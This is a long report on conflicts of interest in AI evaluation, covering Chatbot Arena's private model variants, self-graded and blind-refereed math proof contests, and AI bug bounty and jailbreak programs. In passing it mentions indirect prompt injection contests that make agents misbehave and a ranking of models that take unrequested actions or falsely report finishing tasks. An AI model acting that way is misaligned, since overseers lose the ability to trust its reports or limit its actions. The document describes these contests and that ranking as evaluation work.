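*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is based on data from two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its commercial rivals.

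*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that developers could enter several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see the scores and publish only the best. From January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. They identified the owners by asking the models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong. The abstract of the paper's conference version attributes the 27 variants to "one provider."

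Singh and colleagues simulated how much choosing the best variant helps, but their paper gives two inconsistent estimates, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Arena objected in a published reply that the simulation's result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

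Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model in the real ranking, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped.

Arena is right that it was noise, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from noise. If 95% of scores fall within 20 points of a model's true score, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. New votes would gradually correct the score. Arena promised that when more than ten variants had been in testing at once, it would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 more votes. If the model already had 2,000 votes from testing and all votes count equally, about half of the error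 would remain when Arena removed the label.

Part of the gain comes from real differences between variants, and new votes don't remove that part. In another trial, two versions of a larger Cohere model, each better on different benchmarks, scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that developers end up selecting for the tastes of Arena's voters.

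LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Surge AI, that version answered the question "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate it would expect if voters chose at random. But Surge AI sells training data and has its own reasons to prefer expert graders to the public.

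### Unequal practice

Developers that run their own models for Arena receive the users' prompts, so they get more practice material when their models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. A single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

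Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which it said made up 40.9% of the total rather than 8.8%. The figures differ because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues separately list 29.7% as "open-weight" models, whose developers release the trained model but not everything used to make it. Adding the 8.9% the researchers report for fully open models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

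Arena also says that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that large developers enter more models because they build more. These explanations are reasonable, but the leading developers still get the most practice on Arena's test.

To measure how much training on Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, using GPT-4o to judge their responses against those of Llama-3.1-8B.

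| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The ArenaHard results have some bearing on Chatbot Arena, though Arena replied that they have none because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Rankings on ArenaHard closely track those on Arena, and 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. The experiment shows that training on Arena prompts could raise a score on this kind of question without improving general knowledge. It does not show how many points a developer would gain with human voters, or that any developer trained on its Arena prompts.

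Retiring models can also distort the ranking, because users' prompts change over time. If Arena retires a model that is good at programming before programming prompts become common, the model's score stays too low, and the scores of its former opponents shift too. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of commercial models and a slightly larger share of open ones, 88–89%.

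### Arena's rules and revenue in late 2026

Arena's rules now deal with substitutions like Meta's. Under the policy that Arena (2026) updated on April 30, a developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. The model must become public within two weeks of its score, or Arena removes it. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test that version. A version of the rules on Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires the developer to give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

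Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. LMArena instead made its permission for private testing explicit. Under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, all developers may test multiple variants, subject to capacity, and LMArena privately gives them the ratings and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. This addresses the complaint that only some developers knew about private testing, but it helps a university lab with one model much less than a company with 27.

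Arena defends the practice by arguing that developers would otherwise compare variants privately, and that testing on Arena gives the public early access and a say in which variant is released. However, users see the variants under code names and don't learn the scores of those the developer drops.

These practices predate Arena's main business, AI Evaluations, a paid service for developers and other businesses. The project became a company in April 2025 and began selling the service that September, so fees from the service cannot explain the disparities in the earlier data. The operator of a ranking can favor large developers because it wants their newest models, even if they pay nothing.

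Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid service raised the company's annualized revenue from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that when Arena announced that investment, it said the world needed a neutral third party to test whether AI is safe in real use and that it was taking on the role. Arena also released a preliminary list that ranked models by how often they take actions nobody asked for, misattribute statements or falsely report finishing a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. To judge whether Arena's rankings favor its customers, readers would need to know which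 developers pay it and how much of its revenue each provides.

### When a competitor does the ranking

Iterate.ai competes with several of the companies that its private IBIB benchmark ranks. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) reports how eleven systems performed on 128 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, charts, software tools and databases. Scores range from 88.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.1 for a combination of two GLM models. Running the models cost $246, and Iterate.ai accepted no credits or discounts from their makers.

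Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that Iterate.ai still has a conflict of interest even though it left out its own products, because it originally built the benchmark to check those products before release. The tasks may therefore reflect the work those products do, and other companies' systems may do worse on them than they would on tasks from a neutral author.

The paper's detailed disclosures do help readers see how much the ranking depends on the publisher's choices:

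- **Failed responses.** GPT-5.6 Luna came fifth, but it would have come first if the researchers had left failed responses out of the average.
- **Hosting.** The same Qwen model scored 26, 62 and 68 when three different companies ran it. One of them accepted only four images per request, while some tasks needed thirteen.
- **Formatting.** The GLM combination failed 23 times because it added ordinary text around correctly formatted data. A more lenient program could have read most of those responses.
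- **Precision.** The top nine systems are too close to rank reliably, though their scores run from 88 to 68.

Each choice is defensible, but a publisher could still choose the combination that hurts a competitor most. Stenstrom and colleagues report the alternatives, which makes that kind of selection easier to notice.

The disclosures are much less help in checking the hidden parts. Iterate.ai records a hash of the tasks and answers, as PeerBench does, but a hash can't reveal a mistake that was in the answer key from the start. The benchmark's first final version requires an independent review of the key by two people, which has not yet been done. The makers of the eleven systems got no notice before publication, so they had no chance to respond or dispute a grade beforehand. Iterate.ai also used all its reserve tasks, leaving no unseen ones for a second check.

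Stenstrom and colleagues concede that their safeguards do not make up for the test being private. They suggest applying their procedure to somebody else's public test. Readers could then check the answers, and Iterate.ai would not have chosen the tasks.

### Who else would pay?

Ranking companies can reply that good tests are expensive and that developers have both the money and a use for the results. Running the models can be cheap (IBIB's bill was $246), but writing hard questions takes specialists hours or days, and Arena has to keep attracting voters. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) says he thinks people underappreciate how difficult independent evaluation is.

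Fees from AI developers don't guarantee that a ranking company will survive. Yupp, a rival of Arena, let people use many models for free and sold developers evaluations based on users' choices. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying developers but closed in March 2026 because demand was too weak, according to a Chinese-language report, IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

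The other sources of money also have drawbacks. A data vendor can pay for a ranking with its data sales, but the ranking then also serves as advertising. Investors can cover the costs for a while, but they expect the company to find customers.

Arena has a strong reason to protect its reputation. *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, a note by the investment research firm Sacra, argues that reputational damage would hurt Arena more than it would hurt companies that use benchmarks to help sell data, because the public ranking is Arena's main asset. But few customers would have noticed the private variants, since Singh and colleagues had to collect comparisons for months and question anonymous models to find them.

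The cost of testing justifies charging developers, but it doesn't justify letting them choose which scores to publish. Arena already has the scores of the variants that developers drop, and could publish them at almost no cost. Developers might then test less on Arena, and the public would lose some early access to new models. But if developers would stop paying once Arena published every score, then they are paying partly for the right to hide bad scores.

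## Developers who grade their own models, and blind refereeing as the alternative

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental AI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. Both models scored 35 out of 42. The contest's official coordinators graded the Google DeepMind model's answers, while OpenAI chose its own graders and published its model's answers. OpenAI therefore had a conflict of interest that Google DeepMind avoided.

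### Two gold-medal scores

The IMO has six problems, each worth seven points for a written proof. Both models got full marks on five problems, and OpenAI's model did not attempt the sixth. *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) reported that OpenAI gave its model the same time as the students, two sessions of four and a half hours, without the internet or other tools. Three former IMO medalists graded its proofs. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said they worked independently and settled each score only when all three agreed.

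Google DeepMind entered officially and waited for the IMO to certify its score, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the score of 35 points and said the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow.

OpenAI's defense is that a proof leaves little room for opinion. Wei told Scientific American that readers can agree on whether a proof is correct more easily than on the merits of a poem. The graders were well qualified, and because OpenAI posted the proofs online, any mathematician could expose a mistake.

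The case for official grading is that small deductions can decide a medal. Graders can take off points for a gap in an otherwise sound proof, and gold required at least 35 points. Five perfect answers make exactly 35, so one lost point would have turned either company's gold into silver. The official coordinators had just marked 630 students' papers and had nothing to gain from Google's score. OpenAI's graders may have been just as strict, but OpenAI had picked them and wanted the medal. Some readers also found OpenAI's proofs much harder to follow than Google's, so grading them depended more on judgment.

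No later check appears to have overturned either score. OpenAI still reported its score as 35 of 42 in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), seven months after it published the proofs.

The mathematician Terence Tao raised a concern that applies to both companies. He said that students would do much better if they had several days for each problem, or if their team leader submitted only the best of six attempts and quietly withdrew when none was good. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the developer had not disclosed beforehand. Official grading doesn't resolve his concern, because a coordinator who marks a finished proof cannot see how many attempts came before it.

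The companies also drew criticism over the timing of their announcements, which affected who got the publicity but not the grades. OpenAI announced its score on July 19, after the closing ceremony, and said an IMO board member had asked it to wait until then. Google announced two days later.

### First Proof's first batch

Few people can check a proof in a specialized area of research, so publishing it offers less protection. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tested AI on such proofs in a project called First Proof. They chose ten lemmas, intermediate steps toward larger theorems, from their own unpublished work. They posted the problems on February 5 and the solutions eight days later. Moskowitz writes in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the project had no funding or formal grading, so mathematicians discussed the AI solutions on a message board.

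OpenAI tried all ten problems with a model still in training. It said at least five of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its proof for Problem 2 was probably right, but withdrew that claim within a week because of the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and in some cases picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI admitted that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. An introduction to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, an essay by Kolda, one of the problem authors, called this human input "strictly against the rules." But the organizers could not enforce any rules, because each team ran its own tests.

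Google DeepMind claimed that Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, solved six problems. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) say that nobody intervened while the agent worked. They ran two versions and chose a preferred solution to each problem afterward. By their own ratings, one version solved four problems and the other five, so picking the better answer to each raised the total to six.

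Feng and colleagues asked at least two academic mathematicians about each problem, some of whom were partly affiliated with Google. Before the deadline, three outside specialists approved the solution to Problem 8. A mathematician at Google then expressed doubts, so the team sought more opinions, and the final count was five in favor and two against. If Google had stopped after the first three, it would have reported a unanimous verdict.

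None of the seven graders thought the argument for Problem 8 contained an error. They disagreed about whether its vague steps needed only "minor revisions," the standard Feng and colleagues had set for a correct solution. A developer that sets the passing standard can therefore affect its own score even when its graders are honest. Google made this easier to judge by publishing the split vote along with the prompts and outputs.

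The project also provided some evidence of how well an AI model checks work by a system built on the same family of models. Before any human reviewed the solutions, Gemini 3 Deep Think checked them in the role of a journal referee. It rejected one, revised two and approved the rest, which left twelve solutions from the two versions of Aletheia. The human experts later faulted three of the twelve. One was a proof for Problem 7 that Gemini had already revised, and another was based on a misreading of Problem 5.

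### What publishing the answers repairs

When a developer publishes a full answer, readers can judge it themselves instead of accepting the developer's grade. OpenAI's withdrawn claim about Problem 2 is an example. Publication also discourages developers from claiming too much, at least when they expect experts to read the proof closely.

But a public proof may go unread, or its readers may miss the flaw. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said AI models produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" in the first batch. Models sometimes make the crucial mistake in the middle of a tedious calculation, or cite a real theorem but overstate what it proves. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, said one of the main lessons was how hard the results were to check.

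Aletheia's failed proof for Problem 7, for example, relied on the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the overall shape of a space. The proof assumed that this number must be even whenever a certain kind of symmetry pairs up the points of the space, but that inference requires extra conditions that the proof did not establish. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the error as highly concealed. GPT-5.4 had difficulty formulating a precise disproof, so to test their checking system, the researchers removed a second, dependent proof and stated an assumption that specialists would take for granted.

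Readers also learn little from published answers about how a developer got them. Adamczewski and Bloom list Tao's complaints about AI results in mathematics, including that developers announce successes but not failures and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. In the first batch, public models had solved two problems in the organizers' own tests, and outside groups added one more. OpenAI and Google together claimed eight. Better unreleased models or undisclosed human help could explain the gap, but readers could not tell which from the proofs.

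The volume of AI-written proofs makes the problem worse. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems at once. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of them, or about 234, and it had given the model about 4,000 problems in all. That is a full-solution rate of about 6%. OpenAI supplied the prompts for only ten results.

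For 42% of the 372 results, OpenAI included a complete proof that a computer had checked, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. That left more than 200 results for people to check by reading. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. These figures include only the errors that someone had found, which depends on how many proofs experts have time to read.

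### The second batch, job by job

First Proof responded by taking over the jobs developers had done themselves. The organizers registered a nonprofit foundation, ran the AI systems and recruited referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

Seventeen mathematicians supplied the ten problems, each with an unpublished solution of at most eight pages. They promised not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. Before the test, they also wrote down what was new in their arguments and how hard they thought the problems were, so they could not wait until an AI system had solved a problem to call it easy.

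A single expert, suggested by the problem's author, checked each human solution. The authors also tried their candidate problems on several public models, under an arrangement that kept the companies from retaining the data. None of the models solved any of the ten final problems. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this filter selects for questions that AI gets wrong, so the results probably understate how well AI does on an average lemma. But the filter is less likely to select problems with faulty answer keys here, because the referees read the AI's whole argument instead of comparing a final answer with a key.

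The organizers ran every system on servers they controlled. Each system had 24 hours to solve all ten problems without human help. To take part, a team had to use publicly available models and let First Proof publish its code, outputs and logs. The organizers then replaced the systems' names with random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger.

Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard on June 4 and 5 to referee the solutions. The foundation gave them modest research funding, a practical necessity because grading AI proofs is "kind of a painful, thankless task," as Lauren Williams, another organizer, put it in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

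Two or three referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or worth rejecting. A solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. When referees were unsure, the editors told them to ask whether a specialist could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. The editorial board then used the referees' recommendations to reach one verdict per solution. On June 10 it published its verdicts and reasons, the referee reports, and the human and AI solutions.

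The procedure had no formal appeal. A developer that disagreed with a verdict could use the published record to argue its case, but only after the result was public.

### What the referees found

Four systems produced 39 solutions. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and three university teams entered harnesses, which are programs that call existing AI models many times and have them check or improve each other's work. The table counts the editors' final verdicts.

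| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. No single system solved all seven, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) stresses. Nine of its authors had worked on the UCLA harness, which they disclose. Momus did badly partly because software faults corrupted its run.

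The referees caught errors that a less specialized grader could easily have missed. On Problem 5, about a randomly changing system, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced what it presented as a complete proof, but it cited a theorem as if it held everywhere. The theorem allows exceptions, and ignoring them hid the hardest part of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have trouble isolating the mistake. On Problem 4, the same model attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author. The paper contained no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the result the model was supposed to prove.

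Referees also recognized good work that differed from the answer they had. ProofCouncil solved Problem 5 in a new way and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the one in the human proof. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless. A grader who had an answer key but no expertise might have marked the unfamiliar argument wrong.

The total still depends on what counts as passing, which hiding the systems' names cannot settle. On Problem 2, ProofCouncil followed a published paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, almost line by line in places without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this. The solution passed because the editors had told referees not to mark a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions," however bad its citations. The other two systems that solved Problem 2 also failed to credit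 Schwartz properly, so under a journal's standard the total might have been six problems instead of seven.

### Ties that remained

Problem authors still influenced the grading. They suggested possible referees, and their quick opinions of the AI solutions helped the editors decide whether a solution needed two referees or three. An author might suggest friends, or people who share the author's view of what a good proof looks like. Adding a third referee makes it less likely that an error gets through. If each referee independently missed a fatal error in 20% of flawed proofs, two referees would both miss it 4% of the time, and three would all miss it 0.8% of the time. In practice both percentages are higher, because specialists tend to miss the same errors.

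At least one problem author, Schwartz, seems to have refereed solutions to his own problem. A reviewer of the UCLA solution to Problem 2 complained that other papers were cited and "it is pretty shocking that mine is not." The uncited paper was Schwartz's. He knew the subject better than almost anyone, and the solution passed despite the complaint, so this probably did no harm. But an author who has spent years on a problem may judge an AI's solution more harshly, or defend a result that the AI contradicts.

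Moskowitz reports that the people running the tests also didn't know which system had written which solution, but Abouzaid and colleagues say that the editors did. An editor who favored one system could have interpreted mixed reviews generously, or answered a referee's question about the grades in a way that helped it. The published summaries give little sign of this. They describe no case in which referees disagreed about whether a solution should pass, so the editors had few chances to change the number of solutions that passed. Hiding the systems' names from the editors until they had recorded all the verdicts would be a simple improvement.

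Blind refereeing also doesn't ensure that every system is tested under the same conditions. Errors in OpenAI's online service prevented ProofCouncil from producing a solution to Problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the same problem in a separate retry, and the referees rated its solution essentially flawless. The retry raised OpenAI's total from four to five, while ProofCouncil stayed at six. The university teams depended on a competitor's service, and a developer can affect a rival's score this way without changing the grades, though nothing suggests that OpenAI caused the errors on purpose.

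Anthropic and OpenAI donated to the foundation after it asked for money from companies whose systems it was considering testing. The donations came without conditions, and the foundation used none of the money to pay its editors or directors. OpenAI had less control here than over FrontierMath, because it did not own the problems and could not delay publication. An organization that hopes for another donation still has some reason to avoid embarrassing the donor.

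Readers also cannot check the referees for conflicts of interest, because First Proof keeps their names secret. The problem authors promised to avoid work for AI companies. Extending that promise to the referees, or publishing a summary of their financial ties, would give readers more information while keeping the referees anonymous.

Finally, the test covered only public models. The organizers turned down offers to test companies' internal systems, and the rule excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. The rule is sensible if the aim is to test models that mathematicians can use. But developers often make their most striking claims about unreleased models, and the blind refereeing did not check those claims.

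### The third batch

Anthropic and OpenAI were both donors and competitors in the third batch, whose results First Proof (2026) announced on October 14. At Carnegie Mellon University, thirty reviewers graded anonymized solutions from five systems. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

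A university-led team beat both donors, so these scores don't suggest that the donors received favorable treatment. But the scores can't rule it out, because ProofCouncil itself uses the two companies' models.

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes separate grades for correctness, exposition and attribution. Separate grading avoids the trouble with Problem 2 in the previous batch, where a single verdict had to cover both a correct proof and its missing citations. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

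The organizers also began to penalize wrong answers, to discourage systems from submitting proofs that waste referees' time. Each solution received a correctness score from −1 to 1 and counted as correct at 0.5 or above, while an unanswered problem scored zero. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, answering would raise a system's score on average only if its chance of being right was above 50%. Siege declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. But the headline result is still the number of correct solutions out of ten, which wrong answers don't lower, so a developer that cares mainly about that number has little reason to let its system decline.

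According to the press release, ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. The official verdicts imply that ProofCouncil solved three more, going from six to nine. The discrepancy may arise because the organizers credited it with Problem 6, which they had thought it would probably have solved without the technical failure. In any case, *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

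### Developers who reuse or build a benchmark

Developers can arrange blind grading themselves. In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested their own research agent on problems from First Proof's first two batches. They hid the systems' names, randomized the order of the solutions and had at least three experts review each problem. They reported that their agent solved eight problems correctly in each batch. In the second batch, that was two more than the best official score.

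The scores are not directly comparable. First Proof published the second batch's problems and human solutions on the same day, so outside teams could not get the problems before the solutions were public. Blind reviewers can tell whether a proof is correct, but not whether the system or its underlying model had already seen the solution. Zhao and colleagues also ran their own system, and they caution that the systems they compare had different budgets, underlying models and evaluation procedures.

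It is cheaper to use an AI grader and claim less. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a harness called Ansatz, which its developers ran on the third batch. A second language model compared its results with the published answers, and the paper states that these grades are not reviews of the proofs. This comparison can catch a wrong conclusion but will miss a false argument for a true one, an error that First Proof's referees spent much of their time on.

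*ProofCouncil* (2026) had a smaller conflict of interest when a member of its team supplied a test problem. The paper reports that the team sent the AI's solution to three outside experts, who judged the result new and the argument probably correct. The team member then helped them verify the proof in more detail. This order is sensible because the experts formed their opinion before the person with a stake in the result got involved.

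Some developers also write the benchmarks they grade their models on. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a collection of mathematical statements from a Google DeepMind repository and reports how Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro performs on it. Google could therefore have chosen problems that suit its model and graded the answers generously.

The design mostly removes the second risk, because a solution counts only if Lean's proof checker accepts it and it uses no forbidden assumptions. The checker can have errors, and someone once found a way to exploit one, but Lean's developers have fixed that one.

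The researchers also hid existing proofs from the models so that a model could not copy one. They describe their results as illustrations rather than a full ranking, because setting up every competing system properly is difficult. This caution is warranted, because a developer usually knows how to get the best results from its own model, and a rival can lose points because it was set up poorly, even when a program does all the grading. The researchers therefore invite others to run their own tests and contribute problems and proofs.

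Zhao and colleagues, who are outside researchers, tested their agent on 300 statements sampled from the part of the collection that mathematicians had already solved. The agent proved 213, compared with 193 for Seed-Prover and 121 for Claude Opus 4.8 on its own. Zhao's group was also testing its own product, but another team can rerun the proof checker on all 213 proofs without asking Google or Zhao's group to grade them.

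## Bounty programs whose operators judge the claims they pay for

A company that offers a bounty for flaws in its AI system usually writes the rules, decides whether each claim is valid, rates its severity and pays the reward. It therefore judges claims against itself, with its own money at stake.

If a program pays $25,000 for a serious flaw and $1,000 for a minor one, an operator that rates a serious flaw as minor saves $24,000 and avoids some embarrassment. A finder who passes off a minor flaw as serious gains $24,000. Finders can also profit from submitting weak claims. If a claim takes $50 worth of time, submitting it for a $25,000 reward is profitable on average when its chance of success is above 0.2%. A high rejection rate may therefore come from an operator that rejects valid claims or from finders who submit weak ones.

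Operators have some reason to judge claims fairly, because people who are good at finding flaws can take their work elsewhere. But an operator can reject a claim, pay nothing, and still use it to fix the flaw.

### Bounties for defeating safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for "universal jailbreaks," methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024, and its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for "verified" jailbreaks of safeguards the company had not yet released. Participants needed an invitation, and Anthropic ran the program with HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programs. The announcement did not specify who would verify a claim or how a finder could appeal.

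OpenAI ties its top prize to a fixed test. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single method that got past the safeguards on all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several methods. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and raised the reward to $50,000.

A fixed list of questions leaves less room for argument than a general request for serious flaws, but someone at OpenAI still has to decide whether a response counts. If a finder succeeds on only four of the five questions, OpenAI alone decides whether to pay, because it gives smaller awards "at our discretion."

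OpenAI's participants also sign a nondisclosure agreement, which makes sense because a published method could help someone misuse the model. But participants who can't show a claim to anyone else have trouble proving that OpenAI rejected it unfairly, so a lack of public complaints would be weak evidence that the judging is fair. OpenAI could let an outside expert review disputed claims under the same agreement.

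OpenAI runs a separate public program for other safety problems, and its own staff assess the reports. For one category, OpenAI (2026) requires that the problem occur in at least 50% of attempts. Finders can check this before submitting, but the result depends on the number of attempts. In a test of ten attempts, a flaw that works 60% of the time would miss the threshold about one time in six. Other categories require "plausible and material harm," which takes more judgment to assess.

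The operator also decides which failures are eligible. OpenAI's public program, for example, excludes jailbreaks and sends people who find them to its private programs. Anthropic, in a separate bounty for ordinary security flaws, pays nothing for a report too vague to reproduce. This rule protects the company from weak claims and helps honest finders, who can point to a result that anyone with access can repeat.

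### Contests with outside judges

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests in which people compete to make AI agents misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the $171,800 prize pool for Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* in spring 2025. A panel of AI judges assessed each claim immediately. Participants who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to experts from UK AISI and its US counterpart.

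These experts did not work for the companies whose models were under attack, so they had no obvious reason to favor any of them. But they also calibrated the AI judges, so a participant who thought the standard itself was wrong had to appeal to people who had helped set it.

The prize rules reduced the sponsors' conflict of interest, because most of the money was in fixed pools. One pool split $15,000 equally among all successful attacks from the first two weeks. With 3,000 successes, each would earn $5. If the judges wrongly rejected 1,000 of those, the remaining 2,000 would earn $7.50 each, and the sponsors would save nothing. The sponsors could still prefer rejections, since fewer successes would make their models look safer. When someone won an appeal, Gray Swan used their original submission time to decide who had been first, so the delay did not count against them.

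Dziemian works at Gray Swan, which held a similar contest in late 2025 with a $40,000 prize pool and 464 participants. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. An AI judge then scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and each score had to be above 7. Most of the 41 tasks used both checks, while seven used only the program and two used only the AI judge. Participants submitted 67,634 attempts for judging, and about 13% succeeded.

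The organizers based the cutoff of 7 on earlier contests and did not test it on the new data. A stricter cutoff would have made all the models look safer. Reporting the number of successes at cutoffs of 6, 7 and 8 would show readers how much this choice mattered.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all had models in the contest, helped write the paper about it. Gray Swan gave each of these companies only the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, but gave the full data to the British and American government institutes. The institutes could therefore check whether the judging had favored one company, but that company's competitors could not.

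Gray Swan repeated the contest several times in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer, Reflection, is also sponsoring a three-week bounty in which its own model is a target.

### The employee who claimed other people's findings

In 2022, a HackerOne employee whose job involved reading confidential bug reports used some of them to claim rewards. The employee contacted seven customers about flaws others had already reported and collected several bounties through a fake account, according to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain* (2022).

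The employee had started work on April 4. On June 22, a customer told HackerOne that a new report closely resembled an earlier one and that the resemblance probably wasn't a coincidence. Access logs showed that the employee was the only one who had opened all the suspicious cases. HackerOne cut off the employee's access within a day, and payment records later linked the fake account to their bank account.

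HackerOne fired the employee on June 30 (The Stack, 2022). A Twitter account that apparently belonged to the employee had accused HackerOne of making "baseless claims." HackerOne treated the copied reports as duplicates, so the original finders stayed eligible for their rewards. One company the employee had approached, the software maker Sage, had already refused to pay because it recognized the report as a duplicate.

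The employee worked for HackerOne, which assessed the claims, while posing as an outside claimant. HackerOne's chief technology officer said access to the reports was central to the employee's daily work, so the company could not simply have withheld them. But it could prevent anyone who reads claims from also being paid for one, for instance by comparing claimants' bank details with those of its staff. After the incident, it promised better logs, stricter hiring checks, more monitoring of employees and tighter isolation of data.

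An AI developer's bounty program has the same weakness, especially if it pays only the first person to succeed. An employee who reads a promising but incomplete claim could pass it to a friend, who could then complete and submit it first.

### Paying people to write test tasks

Bounties can also pay for the test itself. METR, a nonprofit that measures potentially dangerous abilities of AI systems, offered outsiders $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task they submitted. METR had paid more than $100,000 by the time it stopped taking submissions in November 2024, according to its *Introduction* to the program.

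METR reviewed proposals and told authors which ones were ready to build. After building a task, the author usually had to find a skilled person to try it without special knowledge of the solution. This trial could reveal missing files, unclear instructions or loopholes. But under METR's *Quality Assurance*, the author and the tester could split the bounty however they liked. A tester whose share depended on METR accepting the task had a reason to overlook its faults.

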